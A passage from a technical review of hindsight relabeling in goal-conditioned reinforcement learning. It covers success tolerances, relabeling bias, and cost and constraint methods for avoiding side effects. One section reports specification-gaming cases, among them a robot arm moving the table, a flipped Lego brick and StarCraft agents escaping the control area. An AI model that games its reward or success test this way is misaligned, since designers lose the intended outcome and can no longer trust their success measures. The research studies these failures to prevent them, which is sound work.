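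Other researchers soon used stricter tests. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, a 2017 paper that repeated the three tasks, set the threshold at 5 centimetres for all of them. Plappert and colleagues did the same for the Fetch tasks in 2018, which cut the accepted area for sliding to a sixteenth of its previous size.

Gallouédec, Cazin and colleagues (2021) also used a 5-centimetre threshold throughout *panda-gym*, a set of similar tasks for a different robot arm. DDPG with HER reached 100 percent success at pushing but only about 50 percent at sliding, which it had solved almost perfectly in 2017 with a 20-centimetre threshold. The robot and simulator were different too, so the threshold may not explain the drop. But the two sliding results can't be compared directly, because a shot that missed by 15 centimetres would have passed in 2017 and failed in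 2021.

### Tolerances that combine several errors

When a goal has several parts, designers also have to decide how to combine the errors of those parts. In the fingertip task of the 2018 benchmark, the hand succeeds if its five fingertips are on average less than 1 centimetre from their targets. One finger could therefore be almost 5 centimetres away if the other four were exactly in place.

Plappert and colleagues count a block as correctly turned if its rotation is within 0.1 radians of the goal, and the full version of the task also requires its position to be within 1 centimetre. The rotation threshold is stricter when the block can turn in more ways. If it turns about a single axis, 0.2 of 2π radians, or about 3 percent of orientations, count as success. If it can turn in any direction, the share is (0.1 − sin 0.1)/π, or about 1 in 19,000.

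*Goal Sets, Not Goal States* uses an average over the coordinates that a goal specifies:

d(s, g) = (1/k) × Σ(s_i − g_i)²,

where k is the number of coordinates that count. In the earlier example with the elbow, every coordinate was off by 2 centimetres, and adding the arm to the goal made the state fail. With this average, d is 4 for both 3 and 12 coordinates, so the state no longer fails just because the goal is longer. The drawback is that accurate coordinates can hide a bad one. If the test allows d up to 4, a single coordinate can be off by 3.5 centimetres in a goal with 3 coordinates and by 6.9 centimetres in a goal with 12.

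### Attempts that never move the block

If an attempt never touches the block, every relabeled step counts as a success at any tolerance, because the block is always at distance 0 from the substitute goal. A looser tolerance also counts every step as a success when the arm barely moves the block. Suppose the arm pushes the block 4 centimetres in a straight line, and the block's final position becomes the goal. Every step, including those before the push, succeeds with a tolerance of 5 centimetres, but a tolerance of 1 centimetre excludes the steps before the block is within 1 centimetre of its final position.

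*Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Chuck, Feng and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of relabeling directly. When the block is already at its goal, the arm should avoid it, but from any other starting position the arm has to touch it. Records of untouched blocks therefore teach behaviour that is correct for their substitute goals but rarely useful for the desired ones.

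To fix this, they filter the relabeled data to favour attempts in which the agent's actions affected the object. Checking whether the object moved isn't enough in a game like air hockey, where the puck moves by itself. So they train a model to predict the object's next state and compare its predictions with and without the arm. If removing the arm makes the observed outcome much less likely, they count the arm as having influenced the object. With the filter, agents in simulated tasks could learn from as little as a quarter of the data. The filter changes which successes the agent learns from, but not the test for success.

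Untouched blocks can also inflate the success rate at desired goals. In 2017, the researchers discarded starting conditions that already satisfied the goal, but the Farama Foundation's description of how FetchPush episodes start includes no such check. The block starts more than 10 centimetres from the gripper, and the target can be anywhere in the square. Under these rules, the block starts within 5 centimetres of the target in about 7 percent of episodes, so a robot that never moved would succeed in those episodes. If *GCHR* used the same rules, the success rates of about 10 percent that it reported for standard HER at pushing were hardly better than a motionless robot's.

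### Passing through, arriving and staying

The threshold defines a zone around the target. A block can pass through this zone, end the episode in it, or stay in it. The sparse reward subtracts one point for each step the block is outside, so the return measures how long the block was inside. Four invented 50-step attempts, with undiscounted returns, show how this differs from two common ways of scoring an episode.

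| Steps on which the block is in the zone | Return | Success at any step | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 24 | −45 | Yes | No |
| 50 only | −49 | Yes | Yes |
| 20 to 49 | −20 | Yes | No |
| 20 to 50 | −19 | Yes | Yes |

The third attempt earns far more reward than the second, but only the second succeeds if success is tested at the end of the episode. This conflict mostly disappears for an agent that has learned the task well, because the best policy brings the block to the target quickly and keeps it there. Andrychowicz and colleagues also applied the discount factor to every step, including the last one in each episode, so the value estimates are computed as if the task continued after step 50. This gives the agent a reason to keep the block in place beyond the recorded episode.

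An agent that has not learned to stay at the goal can reach it and still fail if success is judged only at the end of the episode. Bergmann, Leins and colleagues (2024), in *Precision-Focused Reinforcement Learning Model for Robotic Object Pushing*, trained agents with HER and counted an episode as a success only if it ended with the object within 1 centimetre of its target. On a physical robot, one of the agents often brought the object to the target early, then made an unnecessary correction that pushed it away. Those attempts would have counted as successes if being within the threshold at any step had been enough.

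Relabeling can count a brief visit to the goal zone as a success. At 25 steps per second, a puck sliding at 1 metre per second travels 4 centimetres between steps. It would spend about 10 steps in a zone with a radius of 20 centimetres and 2 or 3 in one with a radius of 5 centimetres. It could cross one with a radius of 1 centimetre without ever being recorded inside it. If the program picks a point on the puck's path as a substitute goal, the step that reached it becomes a relabeled success even though the puck didn't stop. Value learning still uses the −1 rewards that follow once the puck leaves the zone, while relabeled imitation copies the shot without using those rewards.

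### How recent benchmarks define arrival

Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 still differ on when the success condition must hold. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which trains robots with rewards from a video-language model, counts an episode as successful if the condition holds at any step, so lifting an object briefly is enough. *OpenRUA* (2026) also counts a success that the robot later undoes. *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?* (2025) requires the robot to be within 1 metre of the object at the end of the episode.

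Some navigation tests also require the agent to recognise that it has arrived. In *AerialDojo-200K* (2026), a benchmark for aerial search, the agent must stop within 3 metres of the target without colliding. A separate "oracle" success rate counts every episode in which the agent entered that region, whatever happened afterwards. An agent that flies past the target without stopping can succeed only on the oracle measure.

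The tolerances often come from the size of something in the scene. *Autonomous Embodied Agents* (2025) uses 0.2 metres, the radius of the robot's base. In *OWMM-Agent* (2025), a robot carries objects to furniture and other receptacles. The paper averaged the diagonals of the receptacles in its test set, excluding very small and very large ones, and used the result, 1.7 metres, as its relaxed threshold and half of that as its strict one. Each number has a reason behind it, but *OWMM-Agent* applies the same two thresholds to receptacles of very different sizes.

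*Beyond Action Prediction* (2026) counts an attempt at its OGBench cube task as a success if the cube is within 4 centimetres of its goal, wherever the arm ends up. Its PushT task limits the combined position error of the block and the agent pushing it, so a badly placed agent can make an attempt fail even when the block is well placed. PushT also requires the block's angle to be within 20 degrees. The goals come from recorded attempts, and in the easiest tier they are only 10 steps ahead of the start. A cube that did not move during those 10 steps would already satisfy the test at the start, unless the program screens out such cases.

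The test used in training can also be stricter than the one used for evaluation. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* compared agents on OGBench manipulation tasks where success depends only on the objects. Agents trained to match the complete state succeeded in 24.5 percent of attempts on average. Agents trained with varying subsets of the state as goals reached 55.0 percent, close to the 60.6 percent achieved by agents trained only on the features used in the official test.

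### Shrinking the tolerance to zero

A stricter test can change which behaviour is best, rather than only requiring the same behaviour to be more accurate. Suppose a robot can slide a puck in two ways. The risky shot lands within 1 centimetre of the target 30 percent of the time and otherwise misses by a long way. The safe shot always lands within 4 centimetres, with every point in that circle equally likely.

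| Tolerance | Risky shot succeeds | Safe shot succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 30% | 100% |
| 1 cm | 30% | 6.25% |

The better choice changes at a tolerance of about 2.2 centimetres, so a designer who sets the threshold is deciding how much to value an occasional near-perfect result relative to a reliable but less accurate one.

*Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) analyses what happens as the tolerance approaches zero. If outcomes include random noise in n dimensions, the probability of landing within ε of a goal shrinks in proportion to εⁿ. Reducing the tolerance from 5 centimetres to 1 makes a hit about 25 times less likely on a flat table and about 125 times less likely in three dimensions. At zero tolerance, the agent almost surely never reaches the goal, so every action has the same value and the reward no longer distinguishes good policies from bad ones.

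Without noise, a suitable action may reach the goal exactly, so the correct values don't vanish. But an agent that explores with random actions still almost never hits the goal, and learning without relabeling fails. This happened in one experiment in an environment with only six dimensions.

HER avoids this problem because it sometimes substitutes the goal achieved in the state being checked, which counts as a success at any threshold. As the threshold shrinks towards zero, the only successes left in the data are relabeled ones. Blier and Ollivier prove that HER is still unbiased, meaning that its average update points towards the correct values, when the environment has no randomness and the agent can reach every goal from every starting state. Their result supports the first view, that relabeling leaves success unchanged, even in this extreme case.

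The result no longer holds when outcomes are random, because relabeling can make luck look like skill, as with the throw into a distant bin. Blier and Ollivier add an action that sends the agent to a random state and leaves it frozen there. They prove that HER overestimates the value of this action for every goal, so correct labels don't guarantee correct values. The error comes from how HER chooses goals for each record, so collecting more data in the same way would not fix it. Plappert and colleagues described nearly the same example in 2018 but said they had not noticed the problem in practice.

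Blier and Ollivier's alternative removes the tolerance altogether. They divide the reward by the size of the accepted region, so that it grows as the region shrinks. In the limit, a network can learn a density q(s, a, g), which measures how concentrated the agent's future arrivals are around g. Each update changes the network's weights in the direction

∂q(s, a, m(s)) + ∂q(s, a, g) × (γ max_a′ q(s′, a′, g) − q(s, a, g)),

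where ∂ is the derivative with respect to the weights and the program draws g independently of the attempt. The first term raises the estimate for the goal that the current state achieves. The second moves the estimate for g towards the discounted best estimate at the next state.

This method is unbiased even when outcomes are random, but its updates vary more, and it learns less efficiently than HER when they are not. Designers also still have to decide on a tolerance. In the puck example, the risky shot has a probability density of about 0.095 per square centimetre at the target, and the safe shot about 0.020. Setting the tolerance to zero therefore favours the risky shot, even if the designer would have accepted a miss of 4 centimetres.

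### Changing the tolerance during training

Because strict tests produce few successes, some researchers start with a looser one. Fournier, Chetouani and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy-based Curriculum Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated two-joint arm to reach points in a plane. Some agents always trained at a tolerance of 0.02, in the simulator's units, while others trained at 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 or 0.05, chosen at random for each episode. All agents were tested at 0.02. Over 10 runs, the agents trained with mixed tolerances were more accurate, even though they had practised less at that tolerance.

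A third version favoured tolerances at which the agent's success rate was changing fastest, and the agent learned better still. This version chose mostly loose tolerances for the first 150,000 steps and mostly strict ones later. Fournier and colleagues suggest the method may work because a movement that meets a strict tolerance also meets every looser one. Reaching one target position doesn't similarly guarantee reaching others.

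Their network receives the tolerance as an input. The same state can be a success in one episode and a failure in another, and without this input the network could not distinguish the two cases. The input would also allow a different kind of relabeling, which keeps the desired goal and changes the tolerance. The FetchPush attempt that ended 16 centimetres from its target would be a success with a tolerance of 17 centimetres. That label would be as correct as HER's and would still use the target the designers chose.

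The tolerance can also follow a fixed schedule. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning for Reaching using Continuous Curriculum Learning* (2020) uses a function to tighten it gradually as a robot arm trains.

Loosening the test and relabeling both provide early successes, so each may add less when the other is already in use. *On the Benefit of Optimal Transport for Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested HER with several tolerance schedules on a task where a point moves around an 18 by 18 area. The tolerance ranged from 0.05, the target setting, to 18. HER helped most when agents always trained at the strict 0.05 tolerance, helped less when the tolerance was random, and did not improve the paper's own schedule.

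### Precise pushing and uncertain positions

Bergmann and colleagues chose a 1-centimetre tolerance because they considered the usual 5 centimetres too large for a robot that pushes objects instead of picking them up. Light objects on slippery surfaces easily slide too far, and a single camera image doesn't show how slippery a surface is. The researchers gave their agent a memory of the whole episode and trained it more often on objects with very low or very high friction. In simulation, its success rate was about 15 percent higher than that of an earlier design for most object shapes, and it needed fewer corrections. All agents trained at 1 centimetre, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have behaved with a looser tolerance.

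On the physical robot, their agent succeeded in about 90 percent of eight trials, while the others succeeded in 25 to 50 percent. The agent also tried to match the object's orientation in the goal image, although the reward checked only position. This may be because relabeling takes its goals from states the object reached, so in those examples the object always matched the goal in both position and orientation. If so, relabeled data can also teach an agent to match a feature that the success test ignores.

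Bergmann and colleagues judged the physical trials by eye because they had no exact measurements of the object's position. Measurement error sets a practical lower limit on the tolerance. If a camera's error has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre in each horizontal direction, a perfectly placed block would pass a 1-centimetre test only 39 percent of the time, but would almost always pass a 5-centimetre test.

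Position errors were also a problem for the lifting policy in the 2017 robot trial. The policy had trained on exact positions, but in the trial a neural network estimated the box's position from camera images. Retraining the policy with random errors of about 1 centimetre added to its observations raised its successes from two of five attempts to all five. The value network still trained on exact observations, so the added errors did not make its assessment of the policy's actions less accurate.

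The test is weak evidence of how well the robot could correct its mistakes. Andrychowicz and colleagues used the camera to set up a simulation at the start of each attempt, ran the policy there and had the physical robot copy the simulated arm's movements. If the real box slipped, the policy could not detect it. The improvement could also be luck. Even if retraining had made no difference, all three failures would have fallen in the first five of the ten trials about one time in twelve. Another referee, in the NIPS reviews, found the robot result "too quickly discussed" and recommended presenting a clearer one or dropping it.

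## Side effects and unintended routes in trained agents

The earlier vase examples are invented, but researchers have recorded real agents that reached their goals in ways nobody wanted. Some of these behaviours are side effects, unwanted changes that the goal does not mention. Others are unintended routes, ways of passing the success test that the designers did not foresee or would reject. Only some of the agents trained with relabeling, so for each case one can ask whether the same reward would have led to the same behaviour without relabeled data.

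### The table that moved

*Specification Gaming Examples*, a list that the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna first published in 2018, includes a case from FetchPush. According to the list, a robot arm trained with HER had to slide a block to a target position on a table, and got it there by moving the table. The list cites an issue that J. Chopra filed in 2018 on the GitHub page of Gym, OpenAI's library of training environments.

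FetchPush measures positions in world coordinates, which are fixed to the room and not to the table. The block's position in the room is the sum of two other positions:

p_block = p_table + p_block on table.

The success test checks only the block's position in the room, which depends on both the block's movement across the table and the table's own movement. In the invented FetchPush episode, the target was 25 centimetres from the block, 20 along one axis and 15 along the other. The arm could push the block that far across the table, or drag the table the same distance with the block on top. Either way, the block would end up at the same coordinates. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, goals can only be placed on top of the table, but each goal is a fixed point in the room and doesn't move with the table. The observation doesn't include the table's position, so the agent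 has no direct way to tell the two routes apart.

Measuring the block's position relative to the table would rule out this shortcut, because after the drag the block would still be at its old place on the table, 25 centimetres from the target. But the agent could then succeed by sliding the table 25 centimetres the other way beneath the block while the block stays still in the room. Requiring the block's position to match both in the room and on the table would rule out both shortcuts, although with a tolerance of 5 centimetres for each, the table could still shift by almost 10.

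Relabeling could have helped the agent discover this route. Suppose that in an early attempt the arm bumps the table and the block moves 12 centimetres with it. Under the original goal, the bump earns −1 unless it brings the block within 5 centimetres of the target. After relabeling, the block's new position is the goal and the bump is a success. However, the reward for moving the table is the same with or without relabeling, so an agent that found the trick through random exploration would have the same incentive to use it. The list also includes an agent that nudged a virtual pinball table so that the ball kept triggering a high-scoring switch, and that entry doesn't mention relabeling.

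It is harder to say whether a simulator fault was to blame. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) cites Chopra's issue as a case of moving objects in unanticipated ways, a category it lists separately from bugs in a simulation engine. Others have called the issue a bug in Gym. Neither description explains how the arm moved the table or why the table could move at all. The simulation was wrong if the designers meant the table to be fixed, but if they meant it to be movable, the simulation worked correctly and the goal was incomplete.

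The only evidence that the agent used HER is one sentence in the list. The claim is plausible, because OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research* announced the Fetch environments together with an implementation of HER. But the use of HER is weak evidence that HER caused the behavior. Because HER was released with the environments and DDPG did much worse at pushing without it, most agents skilled enough to do something surprising in FetchPush would have trained with HER.

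### Pushing and rolling

Plappert and colleagues mention a milder case in their description of FetchPush, where the robot learns behaviour that is "usually a mixture of pushing and rolling". They present this as a fact about the task, not a fault.

Whether rolling a block counts as an unintended route depends on what the robot is for. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) distinguish researchers who want to know whether an algorithm can solve a hard task, for whom a loophole doesn't matter, from people who want the task done in the world, for whom it does. A benchmark designer can therefore accept a rolling block, but a warehouse that ships parcels marked "this way up" can't. A researcher who wanted to study how robots slide objects against friction would also object, since rolling avoids much of the problem.

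Adding the block's orientation to the goal would detect only some of the rolling. A cube 5 centimetres wide moves 5 centimetres each time it tips over an edge. If it tumbles 25 centimetres, it makes five quarter turns and ends up on its side, so an orientation test would detect the rolling. After 20 centimetres, though, it has made four quarter turns and is upright again, just as if it had slid. Detecting all the rolling therefore requires measuring it during the attempt.

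There is no obvious reason to blame relabeling for the rolling. In FetchPush, the sparse and dense rewards both depend only on the block's position, so an agent trained without HER also has no incentive to keep the block flat. Rolling might still be more common with HER, because relabeling turns accidental tumbles into successes. But Plappert and colleagues don't report how often agents rolled the block in each of the four configurations they compared.

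### The flipped brick

In a 2017 experiment by Popov and colleagues, an agent trained without relabeling found an unintended route to reward. It was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on top of a blue one. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the agent was rewarded for the height of the red brick's bottom face while it was not touching the brick, and it flipped the brick over instead of picking it up and stacking it. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite Popov and colleagues' work for its carefully weighted five-term reward.

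This worked because, if both bricks have height h, the bottom face of the red brick is at height h whether the brick is correctly stacked or upside down on the table.

| Red brick | Height of bottom face | Height of centre |
|---|---|---|
| Upright on the table | 0 | h/2 |
| Upside down on the table | h | h/2 |
| Stacked on the blue brick | h | 3h/2 |

Popov and colleagues attribute the flip to a reward that used the wrong reference point on the brick. A reward based on the brick's centre would have distinguished flipping the brick from lifting it.

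HER would not have prevented the flip if the designers had used the height of the bottom face as the goal. A flip would then have achieved the goal "bottom face at height h", and relabeling would have stored it as a success. With the position of the brick's centre as the goal, as in the Fetch tasks, the flip would have failed. Whether the designers use a shaped reward or a relabeled goal, the feature they choose therefore determines whether a flip counts as success.

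Krakovna and colleagues propose a fuller description of the task, in which the red brick's top face must also be above its bottom face, and its bottom face must line up with the top of the blue brick. They warn that designers can easily miss one of these criteria. This is a small version of the vase problem, since none of the conditions concerns anything on the table except the two bricks.

"Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity" attributes unintended solutions to a misspecified task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". It counts the training environment and auxiliary rewards as part of the task specification, along with the main reward. It also notes that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. It doesn't discuss relabeling, but both points apply to it. On this account, hindsight experience replay (HER) could help agents find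 more unintended routes, but the task specification would be the reason those routes count as success. Relabeling may still affect which goal the designers choose.

### Unwanted routes to a goal in other systems

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent collection of such behaviour. It presents 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented accounts from the researchers involved. Many of the anecdotes are not about reaching a goal by an unwanted route. In two of these, the agent never reached the state its designers wanted. A boat in a racing game circled a lagoon to collect points and never finished the race, and a robot claw hovered between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

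Dharna and colleagues divide these behaviours into two overlapping groups, with a boundary they call "necessarily fuzzy". In the first, the reward is flawed, and the agent collects it through behaviour that fits the scoring rules but not their purpose. Fixing this usually means changing the reward. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but the environment allows something the designers assumed was impossible, so the environment is usually what has to change.

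In a hide-and-seek experiment, two teams of simulated agents played in a space with movable walls, boxes and ramps. The space originally had no boundary, and the hiders learned to grab a wall and run away behind it forever. This met the goal of staying hidden, but the researchers had wanted them to build shelters. The researchers then changed the environment by enclosing the space, and changed the reward by adding a penalty for leaving it.

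Later, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" on it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents apply a force to themselves even when they were not on the ground. The hiders learned to push ramps through the outer wall, where the seekers could not use them. The simulation ran on MuJoCo, the same physics engine that the Fetch environments use. In HER's original pushing task, the agent that pressed its box into the table exploited contact forces in a similar way.

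The hide-and-seek agents could not have used standard HER, because they trained with PPO, an algorithm that learns only from steps taken by the current policy. A reward for finding or avoiding the other team was enough to lead them to exploit faults in the simulated physics, so agents can find unintended routes without relabeling.

An experiment with the strategy game StarCraft II is closer to HER's setting because it began without reward shaping. Agents controlled small armies that had to defeat an opposing army, and their rewards rose as the researchers expected. But the agents had learned to run out of the area where the training program controlled them, and the game's built-in AI then took over and fought well enough to win. The account doesn't mention relabeling, so a reward without shaping can apparently produce an unintended route on its own.

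The researchers solved this by changing what happened at the boundary. Dharna and colleagues note that if the researchers had instead penalized the agents when the built-in AI took over, the case would have counted as a flawed reward. Their categories therefore depend partly on how researchers fixed a problem, which may differ from what caused it. For example, Andrychowicz and colleagues dealt with a weakness of the simulator by changing the reward to penalize overlap. The moved table could also belong to either group, depending on whether the fix is to bolt the table down or to add its position to the goal.

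One case in the collection somewhat resembles relabeling. Batra and colleagues (2024) wanted a simulated humanoid to discover many different ways of moving, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. Their method rewards new behaviour instead of performance on a set task. They had assumed that zero contact was impossible, because a walking robot has to put its feet down. But they had removed the rule that ended an attempt when the robot's torso dropped too low. The robot immediately fell over and slid on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground.

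As in relabeling, an attempt that fails at ordinary walking can still count as a way to move with almost no foot contact. That may have helped the method keep such an odd result, but the missing height rule better explains why the robot could do it, since the rule would have ended the attempt as soon as the robot fell.

Details that matter for finding a cause can also change as people retell these stories. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders ran away with a wall and would always win, but in *Specification Gaming Examples* they carry off a box, and do so only in rare cases. According to the same list, the Lego agent had to raise the brick's bottom face above a threshold, while Krakovna and colleagues describe a reward for the height itself. Because the examples in these collections were chosen for being surprising, they can't show whether such behaviour is more common among agents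 that train with relabeling.

### Separating relabeling from the reward

An experiment could separate the two causes by training agents with and without relabeling on the same reward and measuring damage separately from success. The designers would add two objects to the pushing task: a vase on the direct route to the target, so that avoiding it takes extra steps, and a cup to one side, where hitting it gains nothing. Both groups of agents would have the same learning algorithm, success test and number of training steps. The program would record broken vases and cups, but this record would not affect the reward or the decision to stop training.

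Leike and colleagues use this kind of hidden score in their gridworlds. A robotics experiment could also measure how far the table moved, how often the block tipped over and how hard the arm pressed on other objects.

Another possible measure is the physical work an agent does. *Learning to Rearrange with Physics-Inspired Risk Awareness* (2022) calculates the work an agent does against friction when it moves and turns an object. In one task, the agent pushes a box across a floor whose two halves have different friction. In another, the agent has to push one of two boxes with different masses out of a circle. The paper includes this work in the reward as a penalty, and the trained agents learn to distinguish masses and levels of friction.

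The experiment could measure the work done in moving objects without showing that measurement to the agent. Sliding an object of mass m over a distance d takes work of about μmgd, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is gravitational acceleration. With μ = 0.4, sliding a 0.1-kilogram block 25 centimetres takes about 0.1 joules. Dragging a 40-kilogram table the same distance, with the block on top, takes about 39 joules. Both attempts pass the success test, but the difference in work would clearly show that the agent had moved the table.

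Comparing the total amount of damage would be misleading, because agents without relabeling often fail to learn the task at all. These invented results show the problem:

| | Without relabeling | With relabeling |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that reach the target | 5% | 90% |
| Attempts that reach the target and break the vase | 4% | 72% |
| Successful attempts that break the vase | 80% | 80% |

The agent with relabeling breaks the vase on its way to the target 18 times as often as the agent without it, but only because it reaches the target 18 times as often. In this example, relabeling doesn't change how often an agent breaks the vase in the episodes where it reaches the target. The last row would be hard to measure in a real experiment. At a success rate of 5 percent, the 190 test episodes that Plappert and colleagues ran after each round of training would contain only about 10 successes,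 too few for a reliable estimate.

The researchers could avoid this problem by making the task easier, for example by starting the block closer to the target, until both groups succeed about equally often. They could also give both groups the same human demonstrations. If the groups then did the same amount of damage, the reward would be the likely cause. If the agents trained with relabeling did more, relabeling would have added to the damage.

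If the earlier arguments are right, agents that learn accurate values should break the vase and spare the cup, with or without relabeling. Agents that imitate relabeled attempts should hit both objects about as often as the recorded attempts did. Relabeling could also make a difference in value learning if outcomes are random, because HER can then overestimate actions that sometimes succeed by luck. An agent might therefore prefer a violent shove that scatters the block in all directions. Running the experiment with and without randomness would test this explanation.

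Another pair of agents, one trained with relabeling and one without, could have the vase's condition included in their goal. If the damage occurs because the goal omits the vase, adding it should protect the vase in both cases. If relabeling causes the damage, the agents trained with it should still do more damage than the others.

Plappert and colleagues came close to running the basic version of this experiment in their benchmark. They compared DDPG with and without HER on the same rewards, but published only success rates. The observations included the block's rotation, so they could have counted its rolls without adding a sensor.

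*Hindsight policy gradients* tested a different learning method with and without relabeling on a version of FetchPush in which the agent chose from eight actions, each of which changed the gripper's desired velocity. With relabeling, the agent learned good policies using only three substitute goals per episode. Without it, the agent did far worse. Because the two agents differed so much in skill, comparing simple counts of the damage they caused would be misleading, and the FetchPush results don't include such counts.

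Some goal-reaching studies account for collisions but don't isolate the effect of relabeling. RoboBallet penalized attempted collisions but compared HER with a shaped reward, so the agents differed in both relabeling and reward. In AerialDojo-200K, avoiding collisions is part of the success test.

There is little evidence on whether relabeling itself makes side effects or unintended routes more common. We know of no study that compares damage with and without relabeling under the same reward. Agents found unintended routes without relabeling in the Lego, hide-and-seek and StarCraft cases, and with it in the cases of the moved table, the rolling block and the box pressed into the table. The accounts of the last three cases don't compare how often this happened with and without relabeling.

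## Whether costs and rules can restore what the goal omits

Designers who want the vase to survive don't have to put it in the goal. They can instead give the reward two terms:

r = −[goal unmet] − c(s, a),

where [goal unmet] is 1 if the state after the action fails the success test and 0 if it passes, and c(s, a) is a cost for any damage that action a does in state s. When HER replaces the goal, it recomputes the first term and copies the second, because a vase is just as broken whatever the robot was trying to do.

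Requiring an intact vase in the success test, but not in the goal, would violate HER's condition that every state satisfies some goal, because a state with a broken vase would satisfy none. If breaking the vase instead incurs a separate cost, an attempt that breaks it is still relabeled as a success for the block's final position, but its record includes that cost.

### Setting the price

In the vase example, the direct route returns −9.1 and the careful detour −12.3, so an agent with accurate value estimates takes the detour once the discounted penalty for breaking the vase exceeds about 3.2. If the vase breaks on the fifth step, discounting multiplies the penalty by 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.92, so the designers have to set the penalty at about 3.4.

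That penalty protects the vase only if the detour adds no more than four steps. If the careful route took 40 steps, it would return −27.7, and the robot would break the vase at any discounted penalty below 18.6. A robot that never delivers the block gets −50, so if the only way to the target led through the vase, a discounted penalty above about 40.9 would make it leave the block where it is. The penalty sets how much delay the robot will accept to avoid damage, and Cross and colleagues showed how badly a wrong setting can turn out.

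The designers also need a program that detects damage, a record of the damage in the stored data, and a policy whose observations include the vase. Even collisions can be hard to detect. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026), a benchmark for agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings, reports that one way of checking for collisions misses cases where the agent slides along an obstacle and keeps moving.

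Software settings can remove the record of damage. Stable Baselines3 by default leaves the information dictionary empty for relabeled steps. If the reward function reads damage from that dictionary and treats a missing entry as no damage, breaking the vase carries no penalty in 80 percent of each training batch. The original and substitute goals are all points on the same table, so the network has no way to distinguish the records that lack the penalty and learns something close to the average. A penalty of 10 would then act like a penalty of 2, which is too low to save the vase.

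A policy with the restricted inputs of the 2017 experiments would not see the vase, so it could learn to avoid a penalized part of the table only if the vase stood there in every episode.

### A collision penalty under relabeling

Bing, Mavrichev and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Guaranteed Manipulation Based on Reinforcement Learning Planner and Model Predictive Control*, used a penalty of this kind with a method derived from HER. Their simulated arm had to bring an object to a target among moving obstacles, and they found the arm would reach the target despite collisions. They changed the reward to a constant below −1 for a collision, 0 for reaching the goal and −1 otherwise. The collision penalty doesn't depend on the goal, so it remains when the program recomputes the reward for a substitute goal.

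The penalty did not make the policy safe. The learned planner succeeded in only about 75 percent of test episodes in a task with two moving square obstacles, where a single collision counted as failure. The comparison doesn't include the same planner without the penalty, so it doesn't show how much the penalty helped.

Bing and colleagues then combined the planner with a model predictive controller, which repeatedly simulates the next few movements and chooses a sequence that avoids the obstacles. The planner sets an intermediate position, and the controller computes how to reach it. If the controller finds no safe plan, it continues with its previous one, and when that runs out it slows the robot down. Together they succeeded in all 100 test episodes in each of four tasks, though with 100 episodes the true failure rate in each task could still be up to about 3 percent. The controller also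 avoids only obstacles whose position and size it receives.

### Costs in relabeled imitation

Adding a cost to the records has no effect on relabeled imitation, because its loss contains no reward, so designers have to use the cost to select or weight the attempts. In the earlier example, two of ten recorded attempts went through the vase. Deleting those two would remove the behaviour from the data. Giving each attempt a weight of exp(−c), with c = 2 for a broken vase and 0 otherwise, would reduce the two attempts' share of the total weight from 20 to 3.3 percent.

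*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) describes copying only safe attempts as a simple way to learn from recorded data under cost limits. But an agent can't learn what to avoid from attempts that have been deleted. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) reports on navigation policies trained on 200,000 recorded steps, 90 percent from successful episodes and 10 percent from collisions. Mixing the two kinds directly gave the worst success and collision rates of the methods tested. A method that used the collisions as safety information had a collision rate 5.34 percent lower than plain imitation did. The study did not relabel goals, but unfiltered relabeling produces a similar mixture because it turns every crash into an example of how to reach the crash site.

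### Limits on expected cost

Constrained learning replaces the fixed price with a limit. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the goal-reaching version as maximizing expected reward subject to

J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_c(π) is the expected total cost of policy π and d is the limit. A common way to enforce the limit is to subtract λc from the reward, raising λ when the average cost is above d and lowering it when the cost is below. If breaking the vase has a discounted cost of 1, λ settles near 3.2, the price at which the two routes are equally good.

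A limit on the average still allows some damage. With d = 0.1, the best policy breaks the vase in one episode out of ten, because this improves its average return from −12.3 to −12.0. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) argues that limits on discounted total cost cannot ensure safety at every point. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the limit to zero. Since costs are never negative, no attempt may then incur any cost.

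A cost limit of zero can make the task impossible. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) measures a "safe goal rate" and notes that this rate cannot exceed zero if the constraints block the entire path.

Relabeling works with a limit on costs, but the program has to estimate future costs separately for each goal. The cost of a recorded step stays the same when the goal changes, but the policy's later actions depend on the goal. The same push may therefore lead towards the vase for one target and away from it for another.

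### Goal-reaching with relabeling and constraints

In *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Tasks with Recovery Policy*, Cao, Yan and colleagues (2024) added an obstacle to four Fetch tasks and trained agents on recorded attempts. Their method, RbSL, relabels each attempt with a goal it achieved, unless the attempt ends in the unsafe area around the obstacle, in which case it keeps its original goal. One policy learns to reach goals, mainly by weighted imitation of the relabeled attempts. A separate network estimates the future cost of each action this policy proposes, and a recovery policy takes over if the estimate exceeds a limit.

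In a simulated pushing task, RbSL succeeded in 96.7 percent of attempts with an average cost of 0.978. WGCSL, a weighted form of relabeled imitation without the recovery policy, succeeded in 78.3 percent with an average cost of 1.493. Both averages would meet the cost limit of 1.5 that Cao and colleagues set in the main experiments, so a policy can stay within such a limit and still regularly violate the safety rule.

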